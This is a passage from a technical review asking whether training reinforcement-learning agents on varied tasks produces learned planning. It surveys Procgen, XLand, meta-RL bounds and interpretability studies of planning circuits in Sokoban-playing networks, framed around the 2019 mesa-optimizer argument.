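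Networks without memory also scored about as well on Procgen as networks with it. A network without memory can't learn from earlier attempts at a level, so in-context learning isn't necessary for these scores. Such a network could still plan from what is on the screen.

New levels from the same generator also share its regularities. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and avoids obstacles will score as well as one that looks for coins, however many levels the experimenters add.

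### More kinds of map

The effect of breadth is clearer in robot navigation. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to drive to a goal using a laser scanner. Four generators each produced one kind of map: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, or layouts assembled from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. They trained one policy on each kind and a fifth on all four. Every policy trained for the same number of steps and regularly got new maps, so the policies differed mainly in the kinds of map they trained on. The table gives each policy's success rate, in percent, on 1,000 test maps of each kind, averaged over three training runs.

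| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles was nearly perfect on new maps of that kind but crashed in 97% of the mazes. More maps from the same generator would have done little to prevent these crashes. The policy trained on all four kinds of map did about as well on each kind as the policy trained only on that kind, although each kind made up only about a quarter of its training. If each kind had needed a completely separate policy, dividing the training this way should have made it perform worse.

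This policy had no memory beyond its three most recent observations, so it couldn't remember a dead end from a minute earlier, and it never saw a map of the whole area. Training on varied tasks evidently made a reactive policy much more robust without turning it into a planner. It was still limited in the mazes, where it ran out of time in 19% of runs.

Jestel and colleagues then added directions from A*, a standard route-finding program. In this second experiment, the success rate rose from 90.2% for the reactive policy to 98.9% with A*. A* works from the complete map, so the robot gained information as well as a planner, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A memory layer helped the reactive policy but didn't help once the robot had directions from A*.

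### Planning agents on few levels and many

Variety can push training toward planning only if planning scores better than heuristics on varied levels. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does. They compared MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and searches through predicted futures, with an agent that had the same network design and code but no model and no search. Engineers wrote MuZero's search procedure, so the experiment didn't test whether training would produce one.

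After training on 500 levels of each Procgen game, MuZero did better on new levels than the comparison agent. It also beat earlier methods that had trained on almost seven times as many frames. Learning a model can improve how a network represents its observations even if it never plans, so Anand and colleagues also tested an agent that had a model but didn't plan with it. They concluded that planning itself contributes to generalization.

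Anand and colleagues define planning broadly, however, to include both searching before each action and training on the results of searches or on simulated experience. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better training of the network's heuristics. They add that looking a single step ahead may be enough in these games.

They also trained agents on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels. Agents needed fewer levels when they were also trained on an additional task, such as reconstructing the image on the screen. This suggests that extra levels normally help partly by teaching the network to process images, which it can also learn in other ways.

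Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. MuZero did well when it trained on 45 of these tasks together, and also when a familiar task had a new goal position. Planning and the additional training helped much less on entirely new tasks. One likely reason is that MuZero searches for high predicted reward, and its predictions come from the old tasks, so the search can favor actions that the new task doesn't reward. XLand, a later set of generated worlds, addresses this by varying the goals as well as the layouts during training.

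Skipper, the planning agent in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, plans over a small set of imagined checkpoints instead of individual steps. It outperformed a model-free agent when training used a limited set of layouts, but not when every training episode brought a new task. Training rewards only success on the training layouts, and an agent can succeed on a few layouts by memorizing answers, so nothing pushes it to develop a planner. Unless the model-free agent had itself learned to plan, planning gave an advantage only where training did less to encourage it.

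Planners also have their own failures. The same work found that most planning agents that generate their own targets pursue them without checking whether they can be reached. Agents performed much better after they learned to reject unreachable targets. A network that learned to plan would need a similar check before its plans reliably beat its heuristics.

### A robot hand that adjusts to its surroundings

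Training can vary the physics as well as the layout. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. They trained it entirely in simulation. Because a simulation never matches a real hand exactly, they randomized the simulated physics, and an automatic procedure widened the range of variation as the network improved. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so the network only had to carry out the moves.

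Akkaya and colleagues argued that because the network had a memory, endless variation in training would teach it to adapt while it runs. They reasoned that a network of limited capacity can't store a separate way of moving for every possible combination of friction, weight and size, so it has to infer how the current cube and hand behave and adjust. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument about mazes the same year, though theirs concerned search rather than learning from context.

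Limited capacity rules out a separate policy for every setting, but that doesn't mean the network has to learn to adapt. A single cautious policy might work in every setting without adapting, for instance by always gripping tightly enough for the most slippery cube.

To test for adaptation, the experimenters had the simulated hand flip the cube repeatedly. The average time per flip fell over the first flips. Partway through, they erased the network's memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint. Flips then took longer, but sped up again as the hand continued. The parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the recovery must have come from information the network gathered as it went.

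The tests don't show what the network does with that information. It may estimate a few quantities, such as how slippery the cube is, and respond to each estimate in a way fixed during training. Or it may have learned simple corrections, such as gripping harder after a slip. Either would produce the same curves without the network comparing alternative actions. The experiment is good evidence that varied training can produce adaptation, but not that it produces search.

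### How many tasks an adapting agent needs

Training an agent on many tasks so that it quickly masters a new one is called meta-reinforcement learning. In the standard setting, the agent isn't told which task it faces and has to find out by acting. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe what the best possible agent would do. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible task w, and updates it after every step:

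new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(r, x′ | x, a, w).

Here x is the current state, a the action, x′ the next state and r the reward. Suppose a target lies at one of ten equally likely spots on a half-circle. After the agent has found three spots empty, its belief gives each of the other seven a probability of one in seven. If the agent can always see the state of its surroundings, the current state and the belief together contain everything it needs from the past.

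Acting well on a belief can still be simple. The best agent on the half-circle sweeps along it, skipping places it has already checked, and goes straight to the target on later attempts once it has found it. Humplik and colleagues trained an agent that behaved this way. A rival method picked one possible target per attempt and went there, so it took much longer to find the right one. The sweeping agent searches by moving through the world. A fixed rule such as "go to the nearest unchecked spot" is enough to produce this behavior, and the agent never has to compare plans internally.

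The number of training tasks needed for this kind of adaptation varied widely. Fewer than 100 were enough in the simpler environments. In a harder one called Numpad, a rolling robot has to discover the order in which it must visit up to four neighbouring tiles on a 3 by 3 grid, and remember successes and mistakes from more than 100 steps earlier. Numpad has 704 possible sequences, and even agents trained on 90% of them did worse on the rest. Agents that also learned to predict the correct sequence did best. Some other training aids, such as predicting an expert's next action, made agents more likely to overfit to the training tasks.

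Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, proved how many tasks are enough for one particular method. It places a small cloud of probability around each training task, adds the clouds together to estimate the full range of tasks, and finds the best policy for that estimate. With n training tasks that vary in d dimensions, the expected extra cost over T steps, compared with the best possible agent, is at most

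C × T × (log n / n)^(α/(2α + d)).

C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the probability of tasks varies. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n. If α = 1 and one ignores the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in eight.

Far fewer tasks may be enough than this growth suggests, because the theorem gives only a sufficient number. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the threshold. In one of Humplik and colleagues' simpler environments, the agent chose among 20 slot machines with unknown payout rates, so the tasks varied in 20 dimensions. 100 tasks would hardly be enough for a method that has to fill this space with examples, but a rule such as "try the machines and favour those that pay" works for any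 set of payout rates.

Rimon and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions in which the tasks really vary is what matters. A target on a half-circle has two coordinates, but one number is enough to locate it. In their experiments on this problem, an existing method called VariBAD failed on new targets after training on 10 and was almost optimal after 40. With 20 or 30, it did better if it also trained on imagined tasks drawn from the clouds around the real ones. Imagined tasks made no difference at 10, because the real ones were too sparse, or at 40, because there was little left to improve.

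## Agents trained in open-ended task worlds

Both Humplik and colleagues and Rimon and colleagues trained agents on tasks that often differed only in a few numbers, such as the position of a target. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built XLand, a simulated world in which the terrain, objects, other players and goal can all vary from task to task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand and the agents trained there.

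### How XLand makes tasks

An XLand task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is a walled arena of blocks and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player, or one object being near another. A goal can include alternatives, as in "put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere or on the orange floor". Hide and seek uses two relations, with one player trying to see the other and the other trying not to be seen. The co-players are other trained agents, or simple programs that stand still or move at random.

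Stooke and colleagues estimate that an arena of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and that there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games with three alternatives of three relations each. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games and a larger number of tasks, because one game can take place in many worlds and with many co-players. These counts measure the number of tasks better than their breadth, since different goals, such as holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple sphere, can require the same skill.

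The agent sees the arena from its own position and receives its goal as an input. Each episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps. The agent earns a reward for every step on which the goal is met, but it does not receive the reward as an input, so it has to work out from what it sees whether it has met the goal.

### Choosing tasks as the agent learns

An agent learns nothing from a task in which it never reaches the goal, and little from one it has mastered. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the agent and a policy that moved at random each play every proposed task ten times. They used a task for training only if the agent rarely scored high on it but reliably did better than the random policy, and the random policy scored badly.

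Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds for this filter. When one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and better on some, the system replaced the weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of the stronger one. The process ran for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one and also played against it. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to handle objects.

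As the agents improved, the selected tasks had stronger opponents, more competition and fewer alternatives per goal, although nobody had programmed the system to favour these features.

### Results on held-out games

The main test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each with seven different co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. There were also 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek, none of which appeared in training.

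The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible for humans too, for example because the player had to make an opponent hold an object. Earning some reward is a weak measure, since it can mean meeting the goal for a single step out of 900. On a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score on 90% of games. The reference was the best score a mixture of existing agents could achieve, so it may be well below perfect play. On the hand-designed tasks, the agent met its goal for an average of 585 steps.

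The agent never earned any reward on some of the hand-designed tasks. In one group, it had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target, but it fell in and couldn't get out. Training had never included a place it couldn't escape. The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row. In another task, a co-player followed the agent around, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent didn't discover this, but it learned to do it after about 30 minutes of further training on that task.

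### Experimentation and recognizing success

In one hand-designed puzzle, the agent had to get a yellow cube and a black cube near a purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it came upon the right arrangement and stopped. Stooke and colleagues call this experimentation and suggest that it may be a general fallback for situations the agent can't solve directly.

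To stop at the right moment, the agent must recognize success without seeing the reward. Stooke and colleagues looked for this ability by clustering the network's internal states without labels and checking what the states in each cluster had in common. A state's cluster alone predicted with at least 80% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) whether the agent was meeting its goal. But the developers had also trained part of the network to predict which relations in the goal were true, so this knowledge didn't arise from varied tasks alone.

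This agent searched by acting in the world, as did Humplik and colleagues' agent when it swept the half-circle. A rule such as "keep moving objects until the goal is met" would be enough to produce this behavior.

The agent's use of a tool is ambiguous in the same way. When no ramp led to a purple pyramid on an upper floor, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge. It then used a gadget that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp or a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. The second explanation also fits the agent's failure to build several ramps, because each one would have to land in place by luck.

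The clearest comparison of alternatives came from a component that the developers designed. It estimated the future reward for each alternative in the goal, and the agent switched to an alternative when that estimate exceeded the current one for the whole goal. In one episode, the agent was about to take a black pyramid to the orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. The estimate for putting the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply, and the agent took it there instead. The agent chose by predicted value, but only among the alternatives listed in its goal.

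### Why varied tasks were not enough

Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of training tasks did not succeed. In one comparison, removing only the task filter lowered the agents' score on their weaker games by about 65%. In an experiment on early training, agents with neither the filter nor the rewards for undoing goals learned nothing useful.

The unfiltered agents drew on the same enormous space of tasks, and at any moment their tasks were probably more varied than those of the filtered agents. If variety alone produced general methods, the unfiltered agents should have done at least as well. The model of optimization power assumes that every training step supplies about the same number of bits, but in reinforcement learning a step on a hopelessly hard task may supply none.

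As an invented example, take the linear case with 1,000 instances, where each bit of search uses 100 bits of the training budget. A budget of 10,000 bits is then enough for 100 bits of search. If only 2% of practice teaches the agent anything, the effective budget is 200 bits, enough for two bits of search. If a filter raises the useful share to 50%, the effective budget is 5,000 bits, enough for 50. Search is the better use of the budget in both cases, but only the second agent would have much of it. On this view, task diversity makes a general method worth learning, and the curriculum gives the agent enough useful practice to learn one.

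The curriculum by itself may also explain much of how well XLand's agents play. A sequence of tasks that stays just within reach can build complex skills even if the tasks are all alike. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, which became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself. Its opponents kept improving while the rules stayed the same. But AlphaGo's skill is narrow, so a curriculum without varied goals doesn't account for XLand's results on new games.

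A good curriculum also has to choose combinations of environments and opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that selects them as pairs, because the environment and the opponent that each offer the most room for improvement on average may not do so together. Adding more worlds and co-players therefore also makes useful tasks harder to find.

### The Adaptive Agent

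The XLand agent usually had to succeed at a new game on its first attempt. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, the Adaptive Agent, to improve over several attempts. They added hidden rules to XLand about how objects interact. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules lead to dead ends by destroying objects the player needs.

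During training, the agent played each task for one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The arena reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory. Unlike its predecessor, this agent received its past rewards as an input. It could therefore learn in context, finding out on the first trial which objects to combine and combining them faster on the second.

The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, but the agent practiced mostly on an archive of the 1,000 that seemed to offer the most room for improvement. Room for improvement was measured by how badly the agent had predicted its own reward on the last trial. High errors on an early trial may just reflect exploration, but high errors on the last one suggest that the agent still hasn't mastered the task.

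With more trials, the agent did better on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. Bauer and colleagues also had 100 people play 30 hand-designed tasks. The agent's median score rose about as steeply from trial to trial as theirs. Comparing the scores themselves is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. In one, the player had to use a third object to push two others together, because those two vanished when the player touched them. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

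Whether agents learned to adapt depended heavily on their type of memory. A standard recurrent network of the same total size, trained on the same pool with the same kind of curriculum, did not learn to adapt in this way. Adding attention to the recurrent network gave it most of a transformer's performance. Training on varied tasks can therefore reward adaptation without producing it if the network is poorly suited to adapting.

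### Separating diversity, curriculum and scale

The Adaptive Agent combined more tasks, better task selection and a larger network, so its overall success can't be credited to any one of them. Bauer and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one factor at a time. They usually ran each setting only once, because results had varied little between runs.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
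|---|---|---|
| Pool of 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Network size, curriculum, teacher, training steps | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for the larger network |
| One empty room or 4,000 worlds | Curriculum, training steps and roughly the number of tasks | Larger networks stopped helping much sooner in the empty room |
| Random task selection or one of two curricula | Other training settings | Both curricula did much better |
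| Network of 6 to 265 million transformer parameters | Pool, curriculum, teacher, training steps | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials |
| Memory of 600 to 4,200 steps | Pool, curriculum, teacher, training steps | Longer memories did better, especially with more trials |

Only the first experiment isolates the number of tasks, but its headline figures exaggerate the difference. Each task that passed the filter ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, or at least 2,250 steps in all. The 25 billion training steps therefore covered at most about 11 million tasks, so neither agent could have come close to using up even the smaller pool. The larger pool probably helped because its worlds and games repeated less often. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At 11 million tasks, each game would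 come up about 220 times in the smaller pool and 22 times in the larger one.

The larger network gained more from the larger task pool. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting when the pool is small. This is consistent with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose small regression networks needed more tasks to generalize when they had more capacity.

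The second experiment comes closest to testing breadth. The empty room had 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, so it offered about as many tasks as the 4,000 varied worlds. Performance began to fall above 42 million transformer parameters in the room, but kept rising up to at least 75 million in the varied worlds. However, the agents in the two conditions began by imitating different teachers, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the tasks. The researchers also tested each group on its own kind of task. The experiment suggests that large networks are worthwhile only with broad training, but it doesn't show how much breadth improves performance on a common set of new tasks.

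Larger networks performed better only under some conditions. A network with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, and overtook it only when both began by imitating a smaller teacher. Larger networks also use more computation per step. When Bauer and colleagues gave every network the same total computation, performance fell beyond about 57 million parameters.

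According to Hughes and colleagues, the Adaptive Agent shows little that is new after about a month of training, because the richness of its tasks and the size of its network are both limited. Its scores were still rising after four weeks, so it may have been improving at things it could already do.

### Imitating hundreds of tasks, and later agents

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, stacking blocks with a real robot arm and steering simulated bodies. Gato also learned to caption images and hold conversations. Its tasks differed much more in kind than XLand's, but there were far fewer of them. Gato learned control by imitating recorded behaviour, mostly from agents that each specialized in one task. Imitation avoids the problem of hopelessly hard tasks,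 because the recordings show what to do from the start.

Imitating specialists also removes most of the need to work out an unfamiliar task, because a network can do well on 604 tasks by recognizing which one it faces and copying the right specialist. Reed and colleagues tested transfer by training Gato further on four held-out tasks instead of showing it demonstrations, because its input was too short to hold enough of them. Gato's earlier training helped on some of these tasks, but on the Atari game Boxing a network trained from scratch did better. Gato's limited transfer could therefore be due to its short input, the number of its training tasks or the use of imitation.

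DeepMind did not release XLand, but other researchers have built open alternatives. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin et al., 2023) recreates XLand's goals and hidden rules on a two-dimensional grid, with ready-made sets of millions of tasks that run quickly on ordinary research hardware. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) generates tens of millions of tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulation, where an agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The trained agent solved some hand-designed levels it had never seen. After further training, it also solved some levels on which agents trained from scratch failed completely.

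Kinetix also combines variety with a curriculum. Training favours levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

The newest generalist game agents start from much more data. *NitroGen* (Magne et al., 2026) trained a network to imitate 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, it achieved up to 52% more successes than networks trained from scratch. The earlier training therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of the number of hours. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) follows instructions in games it has not trained on, but it is built on the Gemini language model, which had already learned from a vast range of text and images.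 Its success on new games is therefore even weaker evidence about the effect of training on varied games.

### What behaviour can show about planning

A fixed set of memorized answers can't explain the Adaptive Agent's results, because each held-out task had its own combination of goal and rules, and the agent improved by using what it had just experienced. The results don't show that the agent plans. Bauer and colleagues describe its exploration as hypothesis-driven, but a rule such as "try a new pair of objects, and repeat whatever worked" would produce much the same behavior.

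Two results are hard to interpret as evidence against planning. The agent scored the same on its first trial whether it expected one trial or eight. A planner expecting eight might accept a worse first trial in order to learn more, but this may not help in XLand, and Bauer and colleagues point out that training may have discouraged it by rewarding every trial and giving less weight to later rewards. The other result is the XLand agent's fall into the chasm, but a planner that had never met an inescapable place could have made the same mistake.

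When Stooke and colleagues changed the XLand agent's goal partway through an episode, it did almost as well as an agent that had started afresh with the new goal. The agent therefore wasn't following a fixed routine for the episode, but it could still have been using a set of heuristics that take the goal as an input, such as "turn until the named object is in view, then walk toward it".

Tasks with visible rules offer a better test. Suppose a player can read all the rules but must apply several in the right order, and one wrong combination destroys the ingredients. Trial and error would usually fail on the first attempt, but a planner could work backward from the goal. Bauer and colleagues included tasks of this kind, and the agent solved one that human players couldn't. In that task, eight objects stood on a small plateau and the player had to trigger five rules. They attribute the difference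 to the precise control the task requires, so it isn't clear that the agent was better at working out the order. First-trial scores on new chains of rules, with the difficulty of movement held constant, would be more informative.

Even clear evidence of planning in these agents would not show that varied tasks had produced it. The XLand agent was built to compare alternatives. The Adaptive Agent had a built-in model that learned to predict rewards and the agent's actions four steps ahead, and training used the model's one-step predictions to improve the agent's choices.

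## Planning found inside puzzle-solving agents

Unlike the XLand agents, those trained to play Sokoban have no built-in parts that help them plan. They provide the clearest evidence so far that a network can learn to plan by itself. Their training also resembles the million mazes of the 2019 argument, because the rules stay the same across hundreds of thousands of generated levels.

### A game of irreversible mistakes

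In the levels that researchers use most, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a 10-by-10 board whose outer squares are all wall. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never move again, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along it. If that side of the board has no free target, the level is lost, though the player may be able to keep moving for a long time. A box can also block the only corridor to the other boxes. For these reasons, rules such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" often fail.

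Guez and colleagues designed a network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), whose memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. An update computes a square's new numbers from the current picture of the board and the old numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same rule for every square. The three layers run three times before each move, for nine updates in all. The network also receives a summary of the whole board, and its last part turns the result into a move. The design contains no simulator and no tree of possible moves, but its grid-shaped memory suits a game in which each push affects only neighbouring squares.

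The trained network performed well on levels unlike those in training. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one update per move. Guez and colleagues also made a set of hard levels, using only those that an already trained network had failed ten times. A nine-layer version trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard ones in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a small network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

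### More time before the first move

When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A network whose memory had no grid layout didn't improve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and looked at levels it solved only after waiting six steps. Without the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

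The trained agent also often walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles came in the first five steps. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of those early circles. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels. The circles apparently served mainly to give the network more time to compute.

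### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 900,000 levels and looked for its plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal numbers. One probe took the 32 numbers in the network's memory for a square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a Sokoban solution. Similar probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so the network had evidently computed the information itself.

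The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route for a box down a corridor. On that route, the box would have blocked the corridor, and the player couldn't have gotten behind it to push it around the bend. Over the next few updates, the arrows changed to a longer route that works. Bush and colleagues give many such examples, mostly in levels they designed to make plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. The improvement with time is better measured. While the agent waited for five steps, the predictions came steadily closer to what it later did, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

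In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found a readable plan in a ResNet, a standard image-processing network without memory. The ResNet computes its plan afresh at every move, so waiting can't improve the plan.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

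Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar strength. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the first, second and third layers, while random patterns succeeded in 32%, 31% and 4%. The plan therefore affects what the agent does, though the random results show that some of these levels were easy to disrupt.

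The 2024 study edited the network's memory to try to change single box moves in hard levels. The edits sent a box in a chosen new direction in 49% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. Edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end often failed, which could mean that the network evaluates moves before making them. But each edit changed only one square, and the rest of the memory still held the old plan, which might be enough to explain the failures.

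### How a route grows and dies

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this process to individual connections. They sorted the 96 numbers that the network keeps for each square by what they represent, and found that 59 of them store routes. One, for example, is high on squares from which a box will be pushed right. When they erased these 59 at every step, the network solved 57.6% fewer medium levels. Erasing the other 37 reduced the number solved by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

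The process has four parts:

- Boxes and targets start short pieces of route on the squares around them.
- Each piece grows square by square. If "push right" is high on one square, the connections raise it on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other connections extend routes backward from targets or around corners, but those for corners are weaker, so routes go straight where they can.
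- Walls produce negative values. These spread back along the route and weaken it until another route can take over.
- Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The growth rule contains a small piece of a world model, since it encodes where a pushed box goes. This knowledge is visible in the network's connections and helps to build the plan. The theorems about agents with many goals show only that an agent's choices reveal such knowledge.

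Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third part by making the negative values at walls positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the edit in many other situations where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square, and it prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for moves planned well ahead and 49% for moves to be made soon. They tested the fourth part in a level with two equally good routes. After they cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

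They trained four other networks from different random starting values and found the same structure in each. They don't know what makes the network switch between boxes when it does, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Repeated local rules or search?

One could describe all this without mentioning planning. The network applies a fixed rule to each square many times, and each update depends mostly on the neighbouring squares. The maze network DT-Net also worked this way, without comparing routes.

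But a search can also consist of local rules. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding the shortest route, marks the squares next to the start, then the squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the goal. It is a search because it produces alternatives and selects among them by where they lead. The wall experiment shows that the Sokoban network drops routes because they run into obstacles, and the experiment with two routes shows that it selects between alternatives. Heuristics that map the current board directly to a move would not drop routes or choose between them.

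However, the network selects routes in a cruder way than comparing finished plans. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its last stretch grew more strongly. It normally prefers short routes only because they usually reach the target first. This alone doesn't rule out search, since breadth-first search finds short routes for the same reason. But the strength of a route also depends on features such as turns, which have little to do with how good the route is.

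Taufeeque's group reached different conclusions in its two studies. In 2024 they reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and the waiting time a level needed did not track how much work the route-finding program A* had to do to solve it. In 2025 they argued that the strength of a route acts as a rough value, and called the network an agentic mesa-optimizer.

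The later evidence is stronger because it covers how routes compete, which the 2024 probes did not capture. It makes a good case that the network plans, as Bush and colleagues define planning. Whether the network also fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The connections that start routes at targets and cancel them at walls reflect the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but nobody has found a separate score for a whole plan. On a strict reading, the network therefore plans but is not a full optimizer.

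### Whether the number of levels matters

Of these studies, only the one by Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels. They trained the same two network designs, by the same method, on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the three-layer network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the one-layer network's was 33.5 points lower. The design strongly affected how well a network generalized from the same levels. With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect this is because a small set has too few easy levels to learn from first.

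The experiments that varied the number of training levels measured only behaviour. The studies that looked inside the networks all used the set of 900,000 levels and varied the design or the length of training. Neither group of studies therefore shows whether planning weakens or disappears when training has few levels. The small gap at 10,000 levels suggests that the three-layer network learned something general from that smaller set too, but general heuristics could produce the same gap.

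The timing of the change inside the network is a further hint. In the 2025 study, the connections that make directions compete were in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. An attempt at a level lasts at most 120 steps, and a typical solution takes about 30, so the network had made very roughly 160,000 to 630,000 attempts by then. It had attempted the average level less than once, so it had little chance to memorize any. With only 1,000 levels, it would have attempted each one at least 158 times on average. Memorization might then have developed first, as it did in the small transformers trained on few tasks.

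A direct test would train the three-layer network for the same number of steps on sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 levels, with several runs for each. At regular intervals, researchers would use new levels to measure the connections for growth and competition, the success of edits, and the benefit of waiting. Reading future moves from the network would not be enough to show planning, because a network that recalls a stored route for a level it recognizes might contain them too. A recalled route would probably appear all at once, while a planned one grows from the boxes and targets. Adding a wall partway through would also help tell them apart, since only a planner should find a way around it.

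Networks trained on few levels might plan badly only because they had learned little. To prevent this, researchers could train all the networks to imitate an expert's moves, so that none depends on solving levels by luck. Guez and colleagues did this in a separate experiment and found that the three-layer network still generalized better from small sets. If the planning connections appeared even with 1,000 levels, the game's difficulty and the grid-shaped memory would be enough to produce them, and diversity would matter less than the 2019 argument suggests. If the connections appeared only with the larger sets, the result would be the most direct support for that argument so far.

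All 900,000 levels have the same size and number of boxes, so testing the effect of more varied training would need a separate comparison. In the 2024 study, the DRC failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it waited. The 2025 study found that routes fade as they get longer, and that making the connections that maintain them 20% stronger let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Training on boards of many sizes might teach a network to keep long routes from fading, but training on more 10 by 10 levels probably would not.

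## Shared circuits and specialized modules in multi-task networks

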